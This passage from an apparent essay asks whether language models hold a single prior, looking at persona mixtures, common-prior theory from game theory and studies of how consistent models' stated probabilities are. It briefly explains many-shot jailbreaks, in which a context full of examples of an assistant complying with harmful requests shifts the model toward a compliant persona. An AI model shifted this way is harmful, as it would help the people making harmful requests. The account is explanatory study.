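| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The joke | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| No joke | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Report, as common as each persona expects | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Report, equally common for both | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

A designer who took 0.5 as the receiver's prior would predict the fourth row correctly and the fifth wrongly. The two rows have the same laboratory and evidence, and differ only in how people put documents together. A designer studying the claim has no particular reason to know that.

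### Who is speaking and what is true

The philosophy paper *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that a model's output probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. A model asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can agree in many ways besides "Yes", so one candidate rule, the Additive Bridge Principle, equates the model's credence with the total probability of "Yes" and all its equivalents. This handles synonyms, but the rule would fail for the believer and the sceptic even if "yes" were the only way to agree. It gives the model a credence of 0.5, which neither persona has, and a joke lowers that figure to 0.26.

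The example also favors the defender by assuming that a persona says "yes" with a frequency equal to its own probability. People who are 90 percent sure of something usually say "yes". If each persona instead gave the answer it thought more likely, the probability of "yes" would be the share of believers, 0.5 before the joke and 0.2 after it. It would be the same if the believers were only 60 percent sure.

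The model's answer reflects uncertainty about the state (whether the claim is true) and about the speaker. More text can remove the uncertainty about the speaker without changing the uncertainty about the state. After three independent jokes of the same kind, the sceptic's weight is about 0.98 and the probability of "yes" has fallen to 0.11. It fell because the jokes are evidence that a sceptic is talking, not that the claim is false. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* reports a bound that suggests how quickly this can happen. For a mixture of N components, the prediction error in a context of length τ is at most on the order of log(N)/τ.

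Jokes give information only about the speaker, so however many arrive, they cannot push the probability of "yes" below the sceptic's own 0.1. Strong enough evidence against the claim itself could push it as close to zero as one likes, because that evidence would change what the sceptic says.

If the model's distribution is read as one over possible universes, it gives a joint probability for states and speakers, because each universe settles both what is true and who writes what. This reading keeps the probability that a claim is true separate from the probability that the next word is "yes". A good predictor of posts on a flat-Earth forum should expect people there to say that the Earth is flat, but if it also has a probability that the Earth is flat, that probability should be tiny.

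Whether pre-training produces such a second number probably depends on the subject. Representing the facts helps a model predict a thermometer reading or a published measurement, because the text follows the facts closely. On a disputed question, the model may only need to represent who holds which opinion. The third premise is therefore most plausible where writers mostly agree and are mostly right, but persuasion matters most where they disagree.

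### More than one way to split the mixture

So far the believer's 0.9 and the sceptic's 0.1 have counted as facts about the model. But someone chose to describe the distribution with those two personas, and other descriptions may fit the same text. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, writes the style of a model's output as

p(y) = Σ w_φ p_φ(y)

where each p_φ is the style of one author in the training data and w_φ is that style's share of the output. It then allows, as an alternative, one component for each demographic group, such as an age group or the speakers of a dialect. A group's style is itself a mixture of its members' styles, so both versions can give every string the same probability.

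A 0.5 probability of answering "yes" could come from an equal mix of believers and sceptics or from a single agnostic. Asking again helps to distinguish these cases, provided that the same persona gives every answer and the answers are independent given that persona.

| Personas | One "yes" | Two in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.328 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
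| 32% at 1, 32% at 0, 36% at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.343 |

The second answer rules out the agnostic. The mixture in the last row, where most speakers are completely certain, matches the believers and sceptics for the first three answers and differs only at the fourth.

The ambiguity disappears when the sequence of answers is infinite and their order does not affect its probability. De Finetti's theorem says that such a sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter from a prior and then generated every answer independently from it. Falck and colleagues note that whole sample paths determine the distribution of that parameter, while a single prediction does not.

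Aswadi and colleagues use this to estimate a trained network's prior. They start with an empty prompt, let the network generate a long sequence of zeros and ones, and record the share of ones. Over many runs, the distribution of these shares approximates the network's prior for the share. Starting with a non-empty prompt gives the posterior instead. They tested the method on a small transformer trained on sequences in which every share of ones was equally likely. It recovered that flat prior and, after a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the correct posterior. Results were less clear in some other cases. In linear regression, an unfamiliar prompt produced a posterior that matched neither of two reference answers, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the method was at fault.

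They say it is unknown whether the method transfers to large language models. It fits conversation poorly because order matters. A character who has just said "yes" has a reason to say it again. An agnostic who sticks to a first answer would say "yes" twice in a row with probability 0.5, more often than the believers and sceptics in the table. The theorem also identifies only how often answers occur, so a scientist and a fool who both say "yes" nine times out of ten would count as one character.

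So a model's text may not determine its personas' priors. This weakens the case against a single prior as well as the case for it, since an opponent who says that the model contains a believer with a credence of 0.9 is also choosing a description. Some descriptions may still be better than others, because a network might represent some personas internally and not others. Aswadi and colleagues cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences with a known hidden state and found the Bayesian posterior over that state in the networks' internal activity. But they needed the correct posterior to train their probe, and nobody has that posterior for the characters in a language model.

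Marks and colleagues describe evidence from larger models, where some internal features are active when people in the training text are secretive or sarcastic. When researchers inject these features, the Assistant behaves the same way. This favours splitting the distribution by such traits rather than arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that there is a set of complete characters, each with its own prior. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a small transformer on a known mixture of behavioural personas, so that researchers could track the posterior over personas as adversarial examples accumulate.

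### What post-training changes

The argument so far concerns a model trained only to predict text, but the systems people use have also gone through post-training. A defender of the single prior can give up the argument from pre-training and say that post-training supplies the missing connection to the facts, because developers reinforce accurate answers and discourage inaccurate ones. To be rewarded, the model's answers must then fit the facts, whereas in pre-training it was enough for the model to answer "yes" as often as writers do.

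Post-training also narrows the range of speakers because, according to Marks and colleagues, each training episode gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have given the desired response. If nearly all the weight ends up on versions that agree about the facts, the model's probability for an answer will be close to the one the Assistant would give, since little uncertainty about the speaker will remain to distort it.

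How close the answer comes to a credence depends on the reward. Suppose the model's information supports a probability p that a claim is true, and the model says "yes" with probability q. If developers reward it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, its expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = p. The best policy is then to say "yes" exactly as often as the evidence warrants. If they instead give one point for each correct answer, the expected reward is

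pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rises steadily with q whenever p is above 0.5. The best policy is then to say "yes" every time, whether p is 0.6 or 0.99. A model trained in the second way could be very accurate while its probability of "yes" showed only which side it favoured. A designer would have to look for the credence elsewhere, for example in a number the Assistant states when asked.

Researchers can also train models directly for coherence. Kim and colleagues reduced drift by penalizing it during fine-tuning. But the penalty only compares the model's answers with one another, so a model could avoid the penalty and still be consistently wrong.

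*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's strength of belief in terms of its next-token probabilities and argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. On a view like this, the problems with treating a base model's distribution over text as a prior about the world would not settle whether the Assistant has such a prior. The reply from post-training is better than the argument it replaces, because it gives a reason why answers should track the state of the world.

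It still leaves a distribution over personas that the context can shift. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. The prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Context could shift a belief in the same way. Suppose the model judge puts a weight of 0.98 on an Assistant who gives guilt a probability of 0.3, and 0.02 on a character who gives it 0.9. The probability of "guilty" is then 0.31, close to the Assistant's own figure. If the context then includes a lurid passage that has no evidence about the defendant but is 20 times as likely in the second character's documents as in the Assistant's, that character's weight rises to 0.29 and the probability of "guilty" to 0.47.

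## Whether different personas can share a common prior

The personas of a language model could have a common prior even if the network's distribution over text isn't a prior about the world. In economics, a common prior is a relation between people's beliefs. A group has one if a single probability distribution, combined with what each member has learned, produces every member's beliefs. Its members then disagree only because they have different information.

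### Harsanyi's types

The common-prior assumption owes much to three papers that John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. He studied games whose players are uncertain about each other's beliefs or payoffs. Such a player has to guess what the others believe, what they believe about her beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi represented this endless list with a single label, the player's type. Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that a type includes a belief about the other players' types. Each of those types also includes such a belief, so the labels are enough to reconstruct the whole list.

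Harsanyi then added a player called Nature, which draws everyone's type from one distribution at the start. Each player sees only her own type and uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs about the others' types. Players who seem to have started with different beliefs are therefore treated as having started with the same beliefs and received different information.

For example, suppose a bridge has a 0.5 probability of being sound. Two surveyors examine it, and each gives the right answer four times out of five, independently of the other. A builder has read one survey, which was favourable, and a critic has read the other, which was unfavourable. The builder now gives a probability of 0.8 that the bridge is sound, and the critic gives 0.2. Both started from the same prior of 0.5, though they may look like an optimist and a pessimist. Each one's type is the survey she has read, which also determines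 her beliefs about the other's survey. The builder gives a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that the critic's survey was favourable too.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

If the builder and the critic tell each other their probabilities, each can infer what the other has read. The evidence from the two surveys cancels out, so both arrive at 0.5. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a general result: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on.

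The proof uses the same averaging as Bayes plausibility. Suppose it is common knowledge that the builder's posterior is 0.8. Then her posterior is 0.8 in every situation that common knowledge leaves open, whatever she has read. If we average over what she might have read, the prior probability that the bridge is sound, conditional on common knowledge alone, must also be 0.8. If the critic's posterior of 0.2 is common knowledge too, the same reasoning gives 0.2, and a single prior cannot assign both probabilities.

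The theorem needs more than a shared prior and Bayes' rule. Each person's information must never rule out the truth, and each must know what she has and has not learned. Common knowledge is also a stronger condition than each person knowing the other's probability. Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and the builder and the critic each estimate the probability that it is either a 3 or a 4. The builder learns whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The critic learns whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8 or is the 9. Both know how the other's cards are grouped. If the card is a 1, the builder gives a probability of 1/3 and the critic gives 1/2, and each can work out the other's number.

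They disagree despite having a common prior because their probabilities are not common knowledge. The critic cannot rule out a 4. If the card were a 4, the builder would have to allow for a 5 or a 6, and for either of those the critic's probability would be 0. The disagreement ends if they announce their probabilities in turn. The critic announces 1/2, so the builder learns that the card is no higher than 4. If she held the 4–6 group, she would now be certain of a 4 and would no longer say 1/3. She repeats 1/3, so the critic rules out the 4 and moves to 1/3 as well.

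*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that most intellectuals think disagreement can be rational and are surprised that theory often implies otherwise. It traces the issue to whether people share a prior, since people with different priors can easily disagree.

### The betting test

Suppose the builder and the critic have read no surveys but still give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that the bridge is sound, and that this is common knowledge. The builder bets one unit at even odds that the bridge is sound and expects to win 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The critic takes the other side and also expects to win 0.6. Whatever one wins the other loses, so their expected gains would add up to zero under any single distribution.

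Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, prove that two people have a common prior exactly when there is no bet between them for which it is common belief that both expect to win. (Common belief is like common knowledge, except that the beliefs may be false.) The result assumes a finite number of states and measures gains by their expected value, so it ignores dislike of risk. For larger groups, they replace the single bet with a set of side bets whose payoffs add up to zero.

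A bet can expose a disagreement that does not show up in the probability of any one event. Bonanno and Nehring take an example from the economist Faruk Gul, in which one person knows whether it is raining and a forecaster, who does not, gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. The person who knows the weather thinks the two forecasts are equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. The two people do not have different, commonly known probabilities for any event, so they pass Aumann's test. But under a common prior, a forecast of 0.5 would be stronger evidence of rain than a forecast of 0.4, and the person who knows the weather treats neither forecast as evidence.

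Bonanno and Nehring find a quantity that the two value differently. It can be written as a ticket:

| Weather | Forecast | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0 cents |
| Rain | 0.5 | 22 cents |
| No rain | 0.4 | 20 cents |
| No rain | 0.5 | 2 cents |

The person who knows the weather values the ticket at 11 cents whether or not it rains, and the forecaster values it at 12 cents whatever he has forecast. If the forecaster buys it from the other person for 11.5 cents, both expect to gain. A designer who compared two personas one question at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that they shared a prior.

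The test can also miss a disagreement when one person is wrong about what the other believes. In another of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, a game theorist knows how to spell "Harsanyi", while someone else is certain that the spelling is "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees with him. Since he sees no disagreement, it cannot be common belief that both would gain from a bet. The two therefore pass the test, though their "common prior" gives the actual situation zero probability. To exclude such cases, Bonanno and Nehring also require that everyone's beliefs be correct and that this be common belief. A persona who was sure that all educated people put the Earth at the centre of the universe would fail this requirement.

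### Reasons for assuming a common prior

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not that they have their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person. According to Hédoin, Morris finds that most defences of the assumption are pragmatic. One is that economists could explain anything if they could pick any priors they liked. Hédoin objects that they can already pick any utilities they like. He also points out that people trade financial assets all the time, although under a common prior each side would learn something from the other's willingness to trade, and the trade should not happen.

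Harsanyi defended the common-prior assumption by arguing that rational people with the same information have no reason to disagree. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, argue similarly that it would be strange if rational beliefs depended on arbitrary starting features of the agent. It is reasonable to demand that a person's beliefs not depend on such features, but much of a persona consists of them. The prompt "You are Aristotle" gives the model a starting feature that someone chose, and the user wants the answers to depend on it.

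Herbert Gintis, whom Hédoin discusses, traces common priors to a common culture. All of a network's personas come from the same training data, but that alone does not give them a common prior, because the data includes writers who disagree. A network trained to predict both astronomers and flat-Earthers has to reproduce their disagreement.

### Context as private information

One can apply Harsanyi's device to a language model by treating the context as private information. Nature draws a state of the world and a context for each instance. Each instance receives only its own context, and its persona's probabilities are the posteriors given that context.

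Different personas can share a common prior when their contexts report evidence. If one persona's context contains a favourable survey and another's contains an unfavourable one, answers of 0.8 and 0.2 can both come from a prior of 0.5. The designer can check this by putting both surveys in both contexts. If the personas share a prior and update correctly, both should answer 0.5.

The common-prior assumption fails when the context only assigns an identity. Suppose neither instance receives a survey. One system prompt reads "you are a builder who is proud of your work" and the other reads "you are a critic who trusts nobody's work", and the answers are again 0.8 and 0.2. The two personas have no evidence to exchange, so they will still disagree after learning each other's answers, and each will expect to win 0.6 from the other.

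The gap between Aristotle and the Assistant is much larger. Bayes' rule takes a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 only if the new text is 9,801 times (99 × 99) as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The Sun's motion doesn't affect how often users ask for Aristotle, so the instruction to play Aristotle is equally likely either way and should leave the probability at 0.01. If both personas read the same astronomical evidence, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the odds still differ by a factor of 9,801. Enough evidence makes this difference unimportant in practice. After observations that favour the modern view by a million to one, even Aristotle's probability is only about 0.0001.

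A defender of the common prior could let Nature draw the speaker along with the state. In this joint distribution, the Sun orbits the Earth in 99 percent of the cases in which Aristotle speaks and in 1 percent of those in which the Assistant does. Such a distribution can always be constructed if the two personas never meet, because any set of beliefs has an average. But the resulting prior about the Sun depends on how often Aristotle speaks. It is 0.108 if he speaks in one conversation out of ten and 0.892 if he speaks in nine. A company could therefore change the model's "prior" about the Sun by launching an app for philosophy students that makes Aristotle speak more often. And if the two personas meet in one conversation and their probabilities become common knowledge, the betting test shows that they have no common prior.

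A better defence is that the historical Aristotle had less information. He might have shared a modern astronomer's prior and reached 0.99 on the evidence of his time. But telling a model to reply as Aristotle adds text to its context without removing any astronomy from its weights, and Bayes' rule has no step for forgetting. Bonanno and Nehring discuss this difficulty for a person whose memory fails, and note that she has no well-defined prior to update on. They propose treating her earlier and later selves as different people and asking whether their beliefs agree.

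The same approach gives a test for Aristotle. Suppose he shares the Assistant's prior, trusts its reasoning, and knows that it has all his evidence plus two thousand more years of evidence. He should then adopt the Assistant's 0.01 as soon as he hears it. If he argues back, he has a different prior, doubts the Assistant's reasoning, or doubts that it has all his evidence.

Many instructions both assign a persona and provide evidence. A company might ask for a sceptical auditor because it already suspects fraud. Suppose that the prior probability of fraud is 0.1 and that companies with fraud are twice as likely to write this instruction. As evidence, the instruction raises the probability to 0.18. If the model gives 0.6 when playing the auditor, its odds are 13.5 times the prior odds. The evidence accounts for a factor of 2, and the persona accounts for the remaining factor of 6.75.

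Differences in priors are easier to separate from differences in information with a language model than with people. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, considers people with different priors that give positive probability to the same states. He shows that, for any finite number of levels of belief about belief, a model with a common prior reproduces these people's beliefs at all those levels, with private information accounting for every difference between them. So nobody can rule out a common prior by asking people what they believe, what they think others believe, and so on up to some finite level. With people, there may always be some evidence that the questioner has not seen. Instances of one language model have the same weights, so apart from chance in drawing tokens, any difference between them comes from their contexts, which a designer with access to them can read. If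 the answers still differ when the contexts contain the same evidence and differ only in the identity they assign, hidden evidence cannot explain the difference.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, uses the term "pre-prior" for an agent's beliefs about where priors came from. For an agent's prior and pre-prior to be consistent, the agent must think that its prior would have been different only in situations where the relevant chances were different too. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

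Hanson's argument is about Bayesian agents, but it also applies to an enacted Aristotle. The enacted Aristotle gives a probability of 0.99 because someone typed his name, which is unrelated to the facts about the Sun. If he accepted this explanation, he could not consistently keep a prior different from the Assistant's. In character, though, he would presumably say that he got his view from watching the sky. He and the Assistant would then disagree about where his prior came from, and Hanson says that different priors require this kind of disagreement.

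### Whether there was ever an earlier stage

Harsanyi's device starts at a point before anyone has any information. Card players are in that position before the deal, but most people never are. This became an issue after Aumann (1987) argued, in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, that rational players with a common prior will always end up in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player acts on a signal from a shared random source, and nobody can gain by acting otherwise.

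Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that the model has two interpretations and that neither supports this conclusion. If the players really held the prior at some earlier time, there is no general reason why their priors should have been the same. If the model is only a way of writing down what the players now believe about each other, the earlier stage is meaningless, and so is the assumption that they shared a prior then. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, similarly argue that the reasons for assuming that all the players know the model do not justify assuming that they have a prior over its states.

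Aumann answered in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as situations in axiomatic arguments often are. According to Hédoin, he proved that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always have the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin considers this circular, because the second condition already states the common-prior assumption informally. Bonanno and Nehring's betting test avoids this dispute because it uses only people's current beliefs.

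Gul was writing about people, and applying his complaint to a network takes further argument. Developers can save a network's weights before any conversation begins, and this looks like the real earlier stage that most people lack. But it is hard to say who would hold a prior at that stage, because there is no persona without a context and, on Shanahan and colleagues' account, the simulator has no beliefs of its own. The builder and the critic cannot have agreed about the bridge then, since neither of them existed.

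Post-training helps somewhat by providing a default speaker, the Assistant. A developer could ask it about the bridge under a bare system prompt and treat its answer as the prior. If the Assistant has beliefs, then someone holds that prior before any persona is assigned. But the builder's 0.8 and the critic's 0.2 still aren't updates from the Assistant's answer, because the instructions that produced them contain no evidence about the bridge.

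The defender could instead follow Aumann and treat the prior stage as hypothetical, so that the weights need not contain anything that holds the prior. But the hypothetical prior must still produce the personas' current beliefs, and no prior can do so without the surveys when the personas' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are common knowledge.

Gul also objected that players at the earlier stage would need beliefs about their own future actions. A language model is better suited to this requirement than a person, because its next-token probabilities are predictions of its own words. However, those probabilities need not include a prior about the bridge.

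### Which common prior persuasion needs

Whether the personas share a prior with each other is a separate question from whether the designer shares one with the persona that answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow's basic model has a single receiver, so it requires only that the designer and the answering persona share a prior. Even this isn't necessary, since a designer can work with a receiver whose prior differs from its own if it knows both priors.

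The personas may therefore disagree with each other as long as the designer knows which one will answer and what its prior is. Suppose a prosecutor faces a judge with a prior of 0.3 on Monday and another with a prior of 0.2 on Tuesday. He can design his investigation to return "g" for 3/7 of innocent defendants on Monday and for 1/4 of them on Tuesday. Each judge reaches exactly 0.5 after a "g" and convicts.

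Conversely, knowing that the personas share a common prior is not enough for the designer to predict how they will respond to a signal. The builder and the critic who have read surveys share a prior of 0.5 that the bridge is sound, but they are at 0.8 and 0.2 when the designer's signal arrives. Suppose the signal is a new report that is four times as likely if the bridge is unsound as if it is sound. The report would lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.2, but it moves the builder to 0.5 and the critic to about 0.06. The relevant prior for the designer is the persona's belief just before the signal, which already includes the evidence in its context.

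A common prior among the personas is useful when the signal might change which persona answers. Suppose the model judge starts with a prior of 0.3, and the prosecutor's "g" causes the model to answer as another character. If that character has the same prior and treats the context as the same evidence, it reaches the same posterior of 0.5. The designer's prediction of the receiver's belief then still holds, though the new character might need more certainty to convict. If the new character's prior is 0.2, the same "g" raises it only to about 0.37, and the character acquits. To predict the verdict, the designer would then need to know which personas could answer after each signal, how likely each one is to answer, and what prior each one has.

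## Whether a model's stated probabilities fit one belief across prompts

The designer needs the persona's prior even if only one persona ever answers. A judge who puts guilt at 0.3 should put innocence at 0.7 and refuse to bet on guilt at even odds. If a model's answers are consistent in this way, one number accounts for all of them and the designer can use it as μ₀, but if the number changes with the wording of the question, the designer gets a different μ₀ from each wording. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested for this consistency without changing the persona, and their results look contradictory at first.

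### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. For every case, they suppose that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that some statement is true, and that its answers to different prompts are related only through z. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of "yes" follows

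log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β. When a prompt asks for a probability outright, the answers scatter around z itself. Smolin and Wilder call the spread of z over all the cases a prior distribution, but it only describes how the model's beliefs vary from case to case. It isn't a prior that the model holds about any one of them.

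The study covered nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). Each model saw 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, it read a patient's age, medical history and other details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

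Every case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the statement was, with the answer given as a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, for example whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision on stated terms, in three framings that should be equivalent. One framing told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 percent. Another said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who cares only about the expected result should switch from no to yes at a probability of one third in all three.

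Smolin and Wilder then hid some of the answers and predicted them from the rest. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For the more capable models, the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in these models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the numerical probability alone predicted over 90 percent as well as all the other answers together.

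Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, as it should have if a model's bets depended on one quantity and its estimates on another. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions still helped to predict who was really ill after accounting for z. For capable models, the decisions helped very little, so z seems to contain nearly everything about the patient's condition that the decisions used.

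Because each prompt has its own α and β, a model can fit this scheme and still be inconsistent in a way that matters to a designer. For example, it could state a probability of 0.4 but decline the 2-to-1 bet because it accepts only when its belief is at least 0.5. The weaker models showed such gaps, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent instruction. The strongest model's thresholds hardly depended on the framing and were close to the stated ones. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder made all the framings share one α and one β, then predicted decisions in a framing or domain they had left out of the fit. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

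The 16 prompts vary the decision and its terms, but none of them assigns the model a persona, such as a kidney specialist, a pessimist or Aristotle.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a stricter test. They looked for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together are certain to lose that person money. Such a set exists only if the person's probabilities break the rules of probability.

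Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from the forecasting collection ForecastBench and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules. The rules are that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, that a broad event must be at least as likely as a narrower event it includes, and that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. The system prompt always called the model an expert predictor of future events, so here too the persona stayed the same.

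Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers when each question had a conversation of its own:

| First event | Answer | Second event | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins it | 55% | Total must be 100% |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not do so | 88% | Total must be 100% |
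| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it | 80% | Second cannot be higher |
| Direct conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | 3% | The death toll from it reaches four figures | 10% | Must be equal |

Suppose someone sells the model two tickets about Taiwan, each paying $1 if its event happens. Based on its stated probabilities, the model should pay 35 cents for the first and 88 cents for the second. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends $1.23 and gets back $1.

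The other models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode. When the related questions were in separate conversations, the violation rate was above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and rule. It fell sharply for all three models when the questions followed each other in one conversation. Gemini then broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios, and Gemma in 1 of 30.

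Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation that separate conversations share. Models can also be consistent more easily when the earlier answer is in the context. A model that has just written 35 percent can calculate that the opposite outcome must have a probability of 65 percent. This shows that it can apply the rule, but not that it had a belief of 35 percent before anyone asked.

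The two conversations about Taiwan also resemble the builder and the critic. One instance puts the probability of a blockade at 0.35, and the other implicitly puts it at 0.12. Both have the same weights and system prompt, and neither has received any evidence. If these numbers are really their beliefs and become common knowledge, the instances fail the betting test, so even two instances of one persona have no common prior.

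A designer who wanted to raise the model's probability of a blockade to 0.5 would get very different policies from the two numbers. When no blockade is coming, the designer could send the "high" signal in 54 percent of cases if the model starts at 0.35, but in only 14 percent if it starts at 0.12. If the designer used the first policy on an instance that started at 0.12, the signal would raise that instance's probability only to 0.20.

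### Approximate and exact consistency

The two studies set different standards. Filbry and colleagues count every deviation as a violation, even a tiny one, because raising the stakes can turn any gap into a large loss. They also sampled the answers with some randomness. Suppose a model has a fixed belief of 0.5 in an event but reports 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55 with equal chances. Its answers for the event and its opposite would fail to add up to 1 in two-thirds of cases. A violation rate above 50 percent could therefore come from a model with a single belief and slightly noisy reports. But noise of that size could not produce a total of 123 percent, or a rise from 60 to 80 percent for a narrower event.

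Some of the paired questions also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive and the second is whether he will still hold the post, but he could resign instead. Another pair equates courts blocking a rule on postal voting with courts striking it down, although a court can block a rule temporarily and uphold it later.

Concordance can stay high even when a model's probabilities shift with the wording, because it depends on how the model ranks different cases. Almost any wording will lead a model to rank an elderly patient with diabetes above a healthy young one. If a model's answers for different patients ran from 0.05 to 0.95, they could shift by 0.05 with every change of wording and most pairs would still be in the right order. The same model would fail many of Filbry and colleagues' tests, which compare answers about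 a single event.

The results are compatible because a capable model can have a roughly stable estimate for each case while the exact figure it gives varies with the question. A rough estimate is enough to predict most of the model's decisions, but not to design the prosecutor's best policy, which fails if the judge's prior is even slightly lower than the prosecutor thought.

### Wording that carries information and wording that doesn't

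A model's answer can reasonably depend on the prompt, because the prompt may contain information. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. When the prompt correctly named the type of curve, the predictions moved towards that type and improved. When it named the wrong type, they got worse. Lei and Cooper say that such descriptions act as effective priors. But a Bayesian with a single prior would also change her predictions if she learned that a curve was quadratic, so this result isn't evidence against the model having a single prior.

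Another of their comparisons is harder to reconcile with a single prior. They kept the points and description the same but asked for the heights either in separate queries or in one list. This choice carries no information about the curve, yet the answers differed. Separate queries gave predictions that fitted the observed points better. These predictions also spread out more where the data left room for doubt, at least when the prompt warned that many curves would fit. In a single list, each height depended on the heights already written, and the heights were more consistent with each other, as were the forecasts that the model gave together.

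The language models' final state also depended on the order in which the points arrived, unlike that of a standard statistical model that Lei and Cooper used for comparison. The language models' confidence fell at first and recovered later, although each new point only narrowed the set of curves that were still possible. Lei and Cooper deliberately asked for quick answers without written reasoning, so their results may exaggerate the problem for models that reason first.

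Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied priors in a much simpler setting. They gave small open models 50 versions of a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and recorded the probability of "heads" as the next word. All the models favoured heads. When the prompt described the coin as biased, base models mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed on heads.

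These figures may reflect how common each word is in sentences of this kind more than any belief about coins. A model that gives "heads" 70 percent as the next word might still output 50 percent when asked how often a fair coin lands on heads. In that case, a designer who took the next-word probability as μ₀ would be using a prior about text instead of one about the coin.

Examples had more effect than descriptions. Three flips in the context already brought the models much closer to the right distribution, although even a hundred did not bring them all the way. To see whether the updates followed Bayes' rule, Gupta and colleagues showed the models 50 flips of a coin that landed on heads 75 percent of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that did so 25 percent of the time. A Bayesian can keep two running counts, one for heads and one for tails, with the prior as their starting values. The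 models' predictions fitted this rule better if both counts shrank by a factor γ before each new flip:

heads count → γ × heads count + 1 if the coin lands on heads

tails count → γ × tails count + 1 if it lands on tails

With γ = 0.9, a flip from ten flips ago has about 35 percent of the weight of the latest one. Discounting old flips makes sense if the coin may change, as it did here. But it also reduces the weight of the prior. The starting values would keep only 12 percent of their weight after 20 flips, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would keep them in full.

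### Bayes plausibility as a test

The coin study could compare the models with a known correct answer. For most questions there isn't one, but Bayes plausibility offers another test. If posteriors average to the prior, nobody who knows only a Bayesian's current belief should be able to predict which way it will move. A quantity that behaves like this is a martingale:

E[later belief | current belief] = current belief

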